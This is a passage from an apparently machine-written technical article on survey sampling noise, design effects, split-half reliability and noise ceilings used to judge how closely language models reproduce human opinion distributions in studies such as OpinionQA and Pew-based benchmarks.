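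With weighted data, $n_{\text{eff}}$ replaces $n$ in the noise floor. This multiplies the floor for TV and Wasserstein distance by the square root of the design effect, and the floor for squared distance and the two divergences by the design effect itself. A design effect of 1.9 multiplies the TV floor by √1.9, an increase of about 38 percent. For four equally popular options, the TV floor rises from 0.022 to 0.030 with 1,000 respondents and from 0.069 to 0.095 with 100. The ceiling on OpinionQA's score for 100 respondents falls from 0.964 to 0.950. The correction for squared distance still works under Kish's assumptions if $n_{\text{eff}}-1$ replaces $n-1$.

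A few very large weights can cause most of the loss in effective sample size. If 990 people have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10, the effective sample size is only 597. Pollsters trim large weights to reduce this loss. Capping the ten weights at 3 raises the effective sample size to 963, but people like those ten remain underrepresented.

### Design effects in real surveys

Pew's stated margins of error account for the weights, so dividing a stated margin by the simple margin and squaring the result gives the design effect. The table shows this for Waves 191, 193, 195 and 198 (the August 2026 survey), based on Pew Research Center's methodology statement for each. The first row covers the two 2017 waves whose margin of error was discussed earlier.

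| Survey | Respondents | Stated margin (points) | Implied design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves 25 and 26, spring 2017 | 3,930 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1,200 |
| Wave 191, April 2026 | 3,592 | 1.9 | 1.35 | 2,700 |
| Wave 193, May 2026 | 10,091 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 4,900 |
| Wave 195, June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| Wave 198, August 2026 | 5,166 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 3,800 |

Pew rounds its margins to a tenth of a point, so these figures are approximate. The one for Wave 193 could be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.2. That wave had nearly three times as many respondents as Wave 195 but only about 1.7 times the effective sample size. A likely reason is that Pew can choose panelists for a smaller wave in roughly the right proportions, which leaves less for the weights to correct.

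The 2017 figure matters most for language models, because OpinionQA's polls date from 2017 to 2021. The bills question went to a half-sample of 1,970 panelists, and its floor was 0.013 without weights. With weights, the floor was about 0.023 if the half-sample had the same design effect of 3.2.

Some published margins of error can't be used for this calculation because they leave out the effect of weighting. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (Rosenman and Liang, 2026) lists 14 polls of New York City's Democratic mayoral primaries, and only five have a margin that includes this effect. The implied design effects of those five range from 1.1 to 3.1. A researcher who used one of the other margins without adjusting it would probably set the floor too low.

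The design effect in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, varies from one estimate to another. Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026), in *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*, calculate one for each estimate and take the median of the resulting effective sample sizes. They were checking what the survey gained from 677 extra interviews, mostly with Black, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander respondents. The interviews raised the number of Black respondents from 592 to 833 and the number of Asian and Pacific Islander respondents from 185 to 405. The effective sample sizes rose by less, because the oversampling introduced a design effect of its own.

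### Where the approximation fails

Kish's formula assumes that the weights have nothing to do with the answers. When they do, weighting can make an estimate more precise than a simple random sample. Suppose that the groups of 800 and 200 are supporters of two parties, still 60 and 40 percent of the population, and that 10 percent of the first group and 90 percent of the second favour some policy. The weighted estimate averages 42 percent. Post-stratification fixes each group's share at its population value, so the only noise left is within the groups:

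$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_c P_c^2\,\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c} = 0.6^2\,\frac{0.09}{800} + 0.4^2\,\frac{0.09}{200} = 0.0001125.$$

The standard error is 1.1 points, compared with 1.6 points for a simple random sample of 1,000, in which the number of supporters of each party would vary by chance. The true design effect is 0.46, but Kish's formula gives 1.25 and a standard error of 1.7 points, which would make the floor about 1.6 times as high as it should be. On the bills question, where the two groups differ by only 20 points, the exact calculation and Kish's formula both give 1.7 points.

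Sarig and colleagues also give a variance formula that allows the weights to be related to the answers:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat p_k) = \frac{\sum_h w_h^2\,(x_{hk} - \hat p_k)^2}{\left(\sum_h w_h\right)^2}.$$

For the party example it gives 1.9 points, which is even further off, because it too treats the weights as fixed. A pollster who drew another sample would calculate new weights, which would cancel out much of the chance variation between samples.

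Kish's weighting formula also leaves out clustering. Interviewers who visit people at home usually work in a limited number of places, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so the tenth interview in a village adds less information than the first. If there are $m$ interviews in each place and answers within a place have a correlation of $\rho$, clustering multiplies the variance by about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

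With ten interviews per place and a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same place, the design effect from clustering is 1.45. Multiplying this by a design effect of 1.25 from weighting gives about 1.8, which reduces 1,000 interviews to an effective 550. The Asian surveys that Shankar and colleagues used to score models were clustered. Pew divided each country into units such as provinces, randomly selected places within them, and then selected households. Shankar and colleagues apply Pew's weights to the answer shares, but we cannot tell from the weights alone how much noise the clustering added.

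Repeating the whole procedure gives a better estimate. In a bootstrap, the researcher draws sampling units (whole villages where the survey was clustered, individuals where it was not) at random with replacement from the original sample, recalculates the weights for the new sample, and recomputes the answer shares. After several hundred repetitions, the standard deviation of each share across the repetitions estimates its standard error. Survey organisations sometimes do the first part of this work and publish replicate weights, many alternative sets of weights for the same respondents. Breidt and Opsomer (2007), in *Comment*, point out that an analyst then only has to recompute the estimate with each set and see how much it varies. Where there are no replicate weights, the data may at least identify the sampling units. RDocumentation, a site with manuals for the programming language R, lists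 the variables that do this in the 2024 General Social Survey.

Given a standard error $s_k$ for each option, from whatever method, the floor needs no design effect at all:

$$E[TV(\hat p, p)] \approx \frac12\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\sum_k s_k.$$

### Weighted and unweighted targets

Santurkar and colleagues' definition of the human distribution lets a researcher use either equal weights or the survey's own. Equal weights usually give a lower noise floor, but they compare the model with the people who joined the panel and answered. In the college example, a model that gave the population's true 38 percent would appear to be wrong by 4 points, however many people the pollster asked. Weighting also matters for training. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* describes models fitted to survey distributions. If both the training and test shares were unweighted, such a model could learn the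 panel's imbalances and score higher for matching them.

 The appendix to *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) itself describes Pew's weights as a correction for sampling and non-response bias.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the weighted and unweighted distributions in 15 Pew waves. The two differed by a mean TV of 0.029 for the whole population, 0.040 for groups with one trait in common, such as Catholics, and 0.053 for groups with two. By the triangle inequality, switching from one target to the other can change a model's mean TV by no more than these amounts. They are at most a quarter to a sixth of the models' errors, and switching hardly changed the paper's main results. However, it could reverse a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between two models.

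Part of the difference between the weighted and unweighted shares is noise. Even weights unrelated to the answers would separate the two by about $\sqrt{\text{deff}-1}$ times the unweighted floor. With four equally popular options and a design effect of 1.9, this noise is 0.009 for 5,000 respondents, so most of the 0.029 difference for the whole population is probably a real shift in the target. For a group of 300, the noise is 0.038, so it could explain most of the difference in small groups.

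Two of Rennard and Xypolopoulos's figures on noise are inconsistent. They report a mean design effect of 1.8 to 2.0 by Kish's formula. With that design effect, the TV between the weighted shares of two random halves of a group should be about 1.34 to 1.41 times what the simple floor formula predicts from the unadjusted number of respondents. When they split each group this way, the measured TV was 1.01 to 1.02 times the prediction.

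The gain in precision from post-stratification cannot explain this. A random split keeps people's existing weights, so one half can end up with too many supporters of one party, and nothing corrects for it. For the noise to stay so low, people with large weights would have to give unusually uniform answers across many groups. The figures would agree if the halves in this check were unweighted, or if the prediction used effective sample sizes, but the paper describes weighted halves and a formula with the plain $n$, and its methods section does not reconcile the figures.

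If the design effects are right, a floor that uses the plain $n$ for weighted shares is 25 to 29 percent too low. Correcting the floor would still not account for the models' error. The mean distance between halves was 0.079 for groups with one trait, and 1.41 times that is 0.111, about half of GPT-4o-mini's error of 0.212.

### Weights inside small groups

Pollsters build weights to make the whole sample match the whole population, but a subgroup can remain unbalanced. Pew's benchmarks include party by race, party by age and race by age, but not all three together. The weighted sample can therefore contain the right share of Black Republicans and still have too many older people among them. Si, Trangucci and colleagues warn in *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) that raking biases subgroup estimates when characteristics are correlated differently in the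 sample than in the population.

The design effect for a group also has to be calculated from that group's own weights. In the college example it is 1.25 for the full sample but exactly 1 within each education group, where everyone has the same weight. Wave 198 had 252 respondents born in 2001 or later, and Pew's margin of 7.5 points for them implies a design effect of 1.5 and an effective sample size of about 170. Rennard and Xypolopoulos put the number of Black Republicans in a single wave at roughly 30. With a design effect of 1.9, their effective sample size would be about 16, and the TV floor for four equally popular options would be 0.17.

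In groups this small, weighting can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose a group has the same imbalance as the college example, so the unweighted estimate is 4 points too low on average. With 1,000 respondents, the typical (root mean square) error is 4.3 points without weights and 1.7 with them. With 45 respondents, it is 8.1 points either way, and with 20 it is 11.3 points without weights and 12.1 with them.

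### The case for modelling instead

Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, writes that "survey weighting is a mess". Weights are rarely plain inverse selection probabilities, and there is no agreed procedure for constructing them. Organisations that survey the same population by similar methods weight on different variables (Gelman 2007, *Rejoinder*). Si and colleagues describe a New York telephone survey in which one adult per household takes part, so adults in large households need more weight. But weighting by household size tends to overcorrect, and an earlier recommendation was to use a square root instead.

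Gelman's alternative is multilevel regression and post-stratification. The analyst fits a regression that predicts answers from the characteristics that pollsters would otherwise weight on. Each cell's estimate is a compromise between the answers of its own respondents and the regression's prediction, and the fewer respondents a cell has, the closer it stays to the prediction. The analyst then averages the cells according to their census counts:

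$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat\theta_j}{\sum_j N_j},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of people in cell $j$ of the population and $\hat\theta_j$ the estimate for that cell. This makes it possible to use far more cells than there are respondents. Si and colleagues had 48,000 cells for a survey of 2,002 New Yorkers, and in their simulations the method outperformed classical weighting, especially for subgroups.

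A multilevel model has roughly the same effect as pulling the weights towards 1. In the college example, moving the weights halfway to 1, from 0.75 and 2 to 0.875 and 1.5, lowers the design effect from 1.25 to 1.06, but the estimate becomes 36 percent, halfway between the unweighted 34 and the correct 38. In a multilevel model, the data determine how strong the pull is, and it disappears as the sample grows.

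Gelman concedes that a regression with many interactions between characteristics can be highly variable. A *Comment* (2007) on his paper replies that weighting on the full cross-classification is the most extreme case, because it amounts to a regression with every possible interaction. Any model that smooths some of these interactions should therefore be more precise. The *Comment* also cautions that such a model's stated uncertainty can be wrong if its assumptions about variance are wrong.

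Breidt and Opsomer defend weights on practical grounds. The people who create them know how the survey selected its sample and who didn't respond, and they often have details about respondents that confidentiality rules keep from outside analysts. An analyst who models the answers may lack variables that matter. Gelman grants that regression is a mess too, with its own arbitrary choices, but prefers it because it extends to small groups.

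The published weights are more practical for scoring a language model against the whole population, because one set covers every question in a survey, whereas modelling would require a regression for each of OpinionQA's 1,498 questions. The case for modelling is much stronger for small groups, where Rennard and Xypolopoulos call it the standard method. But a modelled target depends on the regression's assumptions. If the regression wrongly assumes that being Black and being Republican affect opinion independently, a language model that makes the same mistake will look more accurate than it is.

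## How is the limit measured from human data?

The formulas so far need a variance for every answer share, which weights or clustering can make hard to estimate. Researchers who have the individual answers, as OpinionQA's users do, can measure the noise directly by producing another set of human answers and comparing it with the original. They can get the new set by splitting the sample, resampling it or running another survey. Depending on the method, the measured distance between the two sets can equal the noise floor or be twice as large.

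### Halves, resamples and repeat surveys

A split-half comparison takes three steps:

1. Assign the $n$ respondents at random to two halves.
2. Compute the answer shares in each half and the distance between them.
3. Repeat with several hundred new splits and average the distances.

The bootstrap, which the previous section used to estimate standard errors, can measure a distance too:

1. Draw $n$ respondents from the sample at random with replacement.
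2. Compute the answer shares among the people drawn, and their distance from the shares in the original sample.
3. Repeat several hundred times and average the distances.

The most expensive option is a second survey:

1. Put the same question to $n$ new people, recruited in the same way from the same population.
2. Compute the distance between the two surveys' answer shares.
3. Average over many questions, since nobody can afford several hundred surveys.

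The variances of independent errors add up, which gives the size of each distance. A perfect model has no error of its own, so it differs from the survey on option $k$ with variance $p_k(1-p_k)/n$. A second survey has an equally large error, which doubles the variance. Each half has only $n/2$ respondents, so its variance is $2p_k(1-p_k)/n$, and the difference between two halves has variance

$$\frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{n} + \frac{2p_k(1-p_k)}{n} = \frac{4p_k(1-p_k)}{n}.$$

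Total variation (TV) distance and Wasserstein distance grow with the square root of the variance. The table shows the size of both relative to the noise floor, and the TV distance for a question with four equally popular options.

| Comparison | Relative size | TV, n = 100 | TV, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model and full sample | 1 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
| Bootstrap resample and original sample | about 1 | 0.069 | 0.022 |
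| Second survey and first survey | √2 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| One half and the other half | 2 | 0.138 | 0.044 |

For squared distance and the two divergences, the relative sizes are 1, 1, 2 and 4.

The bootstrap therefore estimates the noise floor without any conversion, as long as each resample is compared with the original sample. If a researcher instead measures the model's distance from each resample, resampling noise adds to the survey's own noise, and even a perfect model has a measured distance of √2 times the floor. The bootstrap estimate is slightly low, by about 2.5 percent with 20 respondents, because a sample's variance is on average lower than the population's. A resample also never contains an answer that nobody in the original sample gave.

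Dividing the distance between two equal halves of the sample by two gives the floor for the full sample. Measuring the distance from one half to the full sample gives the same result, because the full sample's shares lie exactly midway between those of the two halves.

A second survey of a different size $m$ gives $\sqrt{1 + n/m}$ times the floor. This factor is only about 1.05 if the second survey has ten times as many respondents as the first.

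### What happens without the conversion

Suppose a model has a TV of 0.14 from a survey of 100 people on the four-option question. A perfect model would average 0.069, so this model's distance is about twice the floor. Two halves of the survey are 0.138 apart on average, which makes the model seem to match the survey as well as people match each other. That comparison is misleading because each half contains only 50 people, while the researcher scored the model against all 100.

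The unconverted distance can show whether a model does as well as 50 people would. For this test, the researcher has to score the model against one half and compare the result with the distance between the halves. A perfect model would average 0.098 and the other half would average 0.138, so an imperfect model can still score better than the other half.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos use the unconverted distance between halves as their noise floor. It is 0.079 for groups with one trait in common, 0.120 for two traits and 0.147 for three. GPT-4o-mini's mean errors of 0.212, 0.238 and 0.269 are 2.7, 2.0 and 1.8 times as large. Since these errors are distances from whole groups, the matching floors are about 0.040, 0.060 and 0.074, and the errors are 5.4, 4.0 and 3.7 times as large as those. If the halves also miss the effect of the weights, a possibility raised in the previous section, the floors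 would be up to 1.4 times as high. They call their floor conservative, which is fair for their argument that models are inaccurate, because a floor that is too high understates the models' failure, but misleading for anyone who wants to know how close a model is to the limit.

One of their own results suggests that 0.120 is too high an estimate of the floor. They predicted the answers of groups with two traits, such as Black Republicans, by adding the real answer shares of Black people and of Republicans and subtracting the population's. The mean TV between these predictions and the groups' actual answers was 0.062. A prediction that is independent of the survey's noise cannot be closer to the actual answers, on average, than a perfect model. These predictions are not fully independent, because the Black Republicans in the survey are also among its Black and its Republican respondents. This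 overlap could bring the distance somewhat below the floor, but a distance of only half the floor would be surprising, so the true floor for these groups should not be far above 0.062.

### Weighted, clustered and panel data

When the researcher splits a weighted survey sample in half, respondents keep their weights. The distance between the halves then reflects the precision lost to unequal weights, and dividing it by two still gives the floor.

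However, a random split can overestimate the floor when the pollster has weighted the sample. In the previous section's party example, weighting by party fixed each party's share and reduced the standard error to 1.1 points. A random split puts more of one party's supporters in one half than in the other, and the original weights no longer correct for this. The typical difference between the halves, divided by two, is then 1.9 points, so the estimated floor is about 75 percent too high. Splitting each party's supporters separately avoids the problem. When a pollster has weighted on many characteristics, the researcher can instead recalculate the weights within each half.

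Clustered samples have the opposite problem. If interviewers surveyed people in a sample of villages and the researcher splits respondents at random, most villages end up in both halves. The peculiarities of the chosen villages then affect both halves alike and do not show up in the distance between them. In the previous section's example, clustering multiplied the variance by 1.45, but the distance between the halves reflects only the simple random part, so the floor is 17 percent too low. Assigning whole villages to one half or the other corrects this if there are enough villages for the halves to be comparable.

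For a panel, each person should stay in the same half for every question. A half that happens to contain too many conservatives will look too conservative on taxes, guns and abortion alike. These shared errors make the average distance over the three questions vary more from split to split, although its mean over many splits stays the same. Drawing a new split for each question would hide this extra variation.

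Data that pool several waves of a panel may contain two answers by the same person to the same question. If these fall into different halves, the halves agree more closely than they would if they contained different people. With a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers, the estimated floor is about 25 percent too low.

Two waves of one panel are not independent surveys either. If half of the respondents took part in both waves and their answers have the same correlation of 0.8, the distance between the waves is only 1.10 times the floor, not √2 times. Dividing that distance by √2 would underestimate the floor.

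### Correlations and reliability

Some researchers score a model on whether it reproduces a pattern in the survey, such as which questions get the most agreement or which societies object most to a behaviour. They report the correlation between the model's values and the survey's, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together in exact proportion.

Sampling noise lowers this correlation even for a perfect model. Suppose that the true values vary across questions with variance $\tau^2$, and that sampling noise adds an independent error with variance $\varepsilon^2$ to each. The reliability of the survey estimates is the share of their variance that is not noise:

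$$R = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

Two independent surveys of the same size would have a correlation of $R$, since they share only the true values. A perfect model also shares the true values with the survey but has no noise of its own. Its correlation with the survey is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau\sqrt{\tau^2 + \varepsilon^2}} = \sqrt{R}.$$

The noise ceiling for a correlation is the square root of the reliability. It is higher than the reliability because it compares noisy human data with a noise-free prediction rather than with a second noisy measurement.

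A survey split into halves has twice the noise variance in each, so the correlation between them is $r = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + 2\varepsilon^2)$. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this into the reliability of the full sample:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

If the true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions and the full sample's sampling error has a standard deviation of 5 points, the two halves correlate at 100/150, or 0.67. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to a reliability of 0.80 for the full sample, so the ceiling is √0.80, or 0.89.

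A perfect model would have a correlation of √0.67, or 0.82, with one half of the respondents, while the other half's correlation with it is only 0.67. A model can therefore predict one half better than the other half does just by estimating the true values well. In this example, its estimates need a correlation above 0.82 with the true values.

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked on this problem in 1904, when he wanted to know how closely different mental abilities are related. Unreliable tests made the relationships look weaker than they were, an effect known as attenuation. His correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of both reliabilities:

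$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{survey}}\, R_{\text{model}}}}.$$

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown each published the formula for predicting how a test's reliability changes with its length. Their halves were sets of test items, while here they are sets of respondents.

The correction for the model's reliability applies when the model's values vary from one request to the next. It estimates how well the model would do if researchers averaged infinitely many requests. The formula for judging the answers they actually collected includes only the survey's reliability.

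### Norms in 90 societies

Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) use all of these steps in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They used ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies of how appropriate 150 scenarios are, such as singing on a bus or flirting at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked four language models to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario five times. For each scenario, they then correlated the estimates with the survey averages across societies.

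A typical average in the survey is based on only 54 ratings. To measure the noise, Eriksson and colleagues ranked the respondents in each society and assigned them alternately to two halves, keeping each person in the same half for every scenario. This single split gives only a rough reliability for any one scenario, but much of the error averages out over the 150 scenarios. After they applied the Spearman–Brown correction and took the square root, the mean ceiling was 0.90. Squaring this gives 0.81, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey was noise.

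The models were nowhere near the ceiling. Their mean correlations with the survey were between 0.23 and 0.33:

| Model | Correlation with survey | Corrected for survey's noise | Corrected for survey's and model's noise | Reliability of model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
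| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.94 |

GPT-5.4 gains most from the full correction because its answers varied most between requests. It moves from just above Claude Opus 4.6 to just above GPT-5, though the correction does not improve its answers. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.90, which corrects only for the survey's noise, raises each correlation by only about 11%. Leaving out averages based on fewer than 20 ratings changed the original correlations by at most 0.02, which also suggests that survey noise was not the main cause of the low scores.

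The covariance between the same two halves measures how much societies really differ. Noise inflates the spread of the survey averages, but the errors in the two halves are independent, so the covariance contains only true variation, and its square root is the spread without noise. The spread of the models' estimates across societies was 43 to 49 percent of the spread of the survey averages, and 47 to 54 percent after this correction. Noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap, and the models make societies look more similar than they are.

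The ceiling of 0.90 accounts only for the noise from having few respondents. Students made up 70 percent of the average society's sample, and a large sample of students can give reliable averages for students without representing the whole society. Eriksson and colleagues found that student averages and full-sample averages were almost identical, but both came from the same pool of volunteers, who were not selected to represent their countries.

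### New questions in Baltimore

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can predict the results of a survey that has not yet taken place. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the profile and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 participants in the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, and had it predict each participant's answers to 22 questions planned for 2026. Twelve of these questions were new to the survey or had a new answer scale. The other ten had appeared in 2024, and one of them also in 2025. The researchers registered the predictions before the 2026 survey began, so the model could not have seen the results. The survey then collected answers from 1,161 people.

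They scored the model on how well it ranked the questions, for example by average answer or by how far city residents' answers were above those of county residents. To see how stable the human rankings were, they split the 2026 respondents in half 1,000 times, using the survey weights in each half. This analysis was not in the registered plan. The ceilings in the table are the square roots of their half-to-half correlations after adjustment with the Spearman–Brown formula. This method is only approximate for rankings.

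| What the questions were ranked by | One half and the other | Ceiling for full sample | GPT-4.1 and full sample | GPT-4.1 and one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| City minus county | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Black minus White | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Full-time employed minus unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
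| Conservative minus liberal | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The ranking by mean answer contains almost no noise, so GPT-4.1's 0.71 reflects its own errors. For employment, the conclusion depends on which limit one uses. Bafna and colleagues call the half-to-half correlation the ceiling and note that the model predicts half the sample about as well as the other half does (0.51 compared with 0.55). This is a fair comparison between the model and about 580 respondents, but the model could still improve substantially, because a perfect model would reach about 0.84 on the full sample, where GPT-4.1 reached 0.57.

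On ideology, the two halves correlated at only 0.35, while a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on answers from the 2024 survey correlated with a half at 0.47. Bafna and colleagues explain that a model can match one half better than the other half does because its predictions have no sampling noise of their own, and that a perfect model would reach √0.35, or 0.59. Correcting for attenuation gives nearly the same answer for a half (0.47/0.59 = 0.79) as for the full sample, where the model's correlation was 0.56 and the maximum is 0.72 (0.56/0.72 = 0.78). The result is fragile, however, because it rests on 21 questions, and removing any one of six of them makes the model's correlation with the full sample statistically insignificant.

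Reliability depends on how much groups differ as well as on how many people respond. The survey had 51 unemployed respondents, compared with 211 conservatives and 412 liberals, so it measured differences by employment less precisely than differences by ideology. The employment ranking was still more reliable, because employed and unemployed people differ widely on matters such as how often they drive, while conservatives and liberals in Baltimore gave similar answers to most of these questions.

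The survey also allows a comparison between two samples, because it asked 44 questions in both 2025 and 2026. The questions' rankings in the two years correlated at 0.98 by mean answer and 0.89 by variance. Both are full samples, so these correlations need no Spearman–Brown correction. But differences between the years also include real change. Average worry about affording food fell from 0.35 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and with more than 1,100 respondents each year, sampling noise would rarely shift that average by more than about 0.05. Treating the whole difference between years as noise would make the limit too lenient.

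A high correlation across questions is weak evidence of distributional alignment, because it can occur even when the model gets the answer shares wrong on nearly every question. In GPT-4.1's simulation, 85 percent of residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16 percent of real residents. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that simulated and human answers followed the same distribution for 20 of the 22 questions.

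### Ceilings from published averages

Researchers often have only a table of averages, with no respondents to split. They can still estimate the reliability if they know the standard error $s_j$ of each value $\hat p_j$, by subtracting the noise from the observed variation:

$$R \approx 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } s_j^2}{\text{variance of the } \hat p_j}.$$

Suppose that a survey includes 100 members of some group, and that the true share who agree averages 50 percent across questions, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The sampling variance averages 0.0021 and the true variance is 0.04, so the reliability is 0.95 and the ceiling on the correlation is 0.97. If the researcher instead correlates the group's differences from the general public, and those differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true variance is 0.0025. The reliability then drops to 0.54 and the ceiling to 0.74,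 so 100 people are barely adequate for this comparison.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) checked a calculation of this kind against real splits of participants. The study compared what 21 language models and human participants associate with abstract words, such as whether "justice" brings to mind emotions or situations. One of its datasets includes individual human responses, about 30 per word. Splitting the participants 1,000 times and applying Spearman–Brown gave a reliability of 0.909 for abstract words and 0.968 for concrete ones. The estimates from averages and standard deviations alone were 0.916 and 0.969. The close agreement suggests that published averages and standard deviations are enough when responses are independent, as they roughly are in such experiments. A clustered or heavily weighted survey would first need correct standard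 errors.

The highest correlation a noiseless model could expect would be the square root of these reliabilities, though Chlapanis and colleagues describe the reliabilities themselves as that limit. For the abstract words the square root is 0.95, and the correction makes no difference because the best model reached only 0.36. It matters more in a task where models rated words on 14 dimensions such as emotion and colour. The best model scored 0.76 on that task, and the paper gives a human ceiling of 0.89 in the main text but 0.78 in the appendix. They conclude in the appendix that there is almost nothing left to improve, but the square root of 0.78 is 0.88, and the model falls clearly short of that.

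### Leaving one person out

Neuroscientists adopted noise ceilings because the brain's response to the same stimulus varies from one presentation to the next, and no model can predict that variation. They often report how much of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise) a model captures.

A related method estimates a lower and an upper bound on the ceiling. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) asked 100 people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter. The people in each group of ten saw the same pairs. For the lower bound, the researchers predicted each person's choice from the majority choice of the other nine. For the upper bound, they counted that person's own choice as well when determining the majority.

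Suppose 70 percent of all people would choose the first sentence of a pair. An ideal model predicts that sentence and is right 70 percent of the time. If the majority choice of nine people is used to predict a tenth person's choice, the accuracy falls to 66 percent, because that majority picks the other sentence in about one case out of ten. If the majority choice of all ten is used to predict their own choices, it is right about 71 percent of the time, because each person's choice helps determine the prediction. No model that gives one answer per pair can do better on those ten people. The ideal model's accuracy lies between these two bounds, which move closer together as the group grows.

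The choice of test items affects how informative such a ceiling is. Golan and colleagues found no significant differences between nine language models on randomly paired sentences. When they selected pairs on which the models disagreed, six of the nine fell significantly below the ceiling's lower bound. GPT-2, an early model that performed best overall, also fell below the lower bound across all the sentence pairs. Earlier researchers had reported that it captured about 100 percent of the explainable variance in brain responses to natural sentences.

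These bounds apply to predicting individual people's answers. On the bills question, the best single prediction is "a little", which is right for 40 percent of people. Leaving one respondent out of 1,000 hardly changes that figure. A model that always answered "a little" would reach this maximum accuracy but still have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.60 from the survey's distribution of answers.

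## What do comparisons between human groups show, and are they a ceiling?

Split halves and second samples show how much two surveys of the same population differ by chance. Papers on language models also report other human comparisons, such as the distance between Democrats and Republicans, how accurately people guess a group's answers, and how consistently people answer the same question twice. These comparisons help readers judge the size of a model's error, but none of them is a noise ceiling, because a model that reproduced the population distribution exactly could do better than all of them.

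### One group against another

Santurkar and colleagues scored the answers of 60 demographic groups against those of the US population, the same way they scored nine language models, which are now several generations old. Every group came closer to the population than any of the models did. They also compared pairs of groups on divisive topics. Averaged over all questions, most of the models were about as far from the population as Democrats were from Republicans on climate change, or agnostics from Orthodox Christians on abortion.

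The comparison with the population favours the groups, because their members are part of it. If a group makes up a share $s$ of the population, its TV from the population is

$$TV(p_{\text{group}}, p_{\text{pop}}) = (1-s)\, TV(p_{\text{group}}, p_{\text{rest}}),$$

where $p_{\text{rest}}$ is the distribution among everyone else. A group that makes up two thirds of the population shows only a third of its real distance from other people, while a group of 1 percent shows almost all of it.

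Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured group distances on 15 waves of Pew's panel. The mean TV between a group and the population was 0.039 for gender, 0.071 for party, 0.080 for race and 0.088 for religion. By the formula above, men and women were about 0.078 apart. The distances differed greatly between topics. Religion divided people most on the majority of waves, race on crime and the economy, and party only on the political waves.

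These distances mostly reflect real disagreement, at least for large groups. Republicans' answers predict Democrats' answers poorly because the two groups think differently. A model that represents Democrats' opinions accurately can match their answers more closely than Republicans do, and only the noise in the survey estimate for Democrats limits its score.

A group's distance from the population is more useful as a minimum standard. Someone who used the poll result for all adults to estimate a religious group's opinions would be off by 0.088 on average. GPT-4o-mini's mean error for groups defined by one trait was 0.212, so where a national poll result exists, it is a better estimate of these groups' opinions than the model's simulation.

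In one situation, the distance between groups does set a limit. If a researcher asks a model a question without naming a group, and compares the same answer distribution $q$ with two groups $g$ and $h$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\tfrac12\big[TV(q, p_g) + TV(q, p_h)\big] \ge \tfrac12\, TV(p_g, p_h).$$

If two groups' answers are 0.30 apart, a model that gives the same distribution for both must have an average error of at least 0.15. Santurkar and colleagues note for this reason that no model can score 1 for every group. The limit disappears when the prompt names the group, because the model can then give a different distribution for each.

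Group distances can also show whether a model responds to the group named in the prompt. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, which introduced a large set of survey results called SubPOP, measured the pairwise Wasserstein distances between the answers of six education groups. The distance between two groups grew with the difference in their education. The researchers then replaced one human group in each pair with a model that had been told to answer as that group. The base version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, did not reproduce the pattern, but it did after fine-tuning on SubPOP, even though the training data covered only two of the six groups.

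### Removing the noise from a group distance

Any measured distance between groups also contains sampling noise. If two groups had identical opinions, samples of 100 people from each would still differ by an average TV of 0.098 on a question with four equally popular options. That is more than the measured distance between the population and the average religious group.

Comparing a group with the full sample gives slightly less noise, because the group's members are in both. For a group of $n_g$ people in a sample of $n$, the floor formula applies with $1/n_g - 1/n$ in place of $1/n$. The table shows the average distance that noise alone would produce if every group had exactly the population's opinions, with 5,000 respondents, four equally popular options and no weights. The group sizes are based on the shares that *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* lists for one Pew wave.

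| Group | Share of respondents | Number of people | TV from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 54.6% | 2,730 | 0.009 |
| Republicans | 29.1% | 1,455 | 0.015 |
| Hispanic people | 15.2% | 760 | 0.023 |
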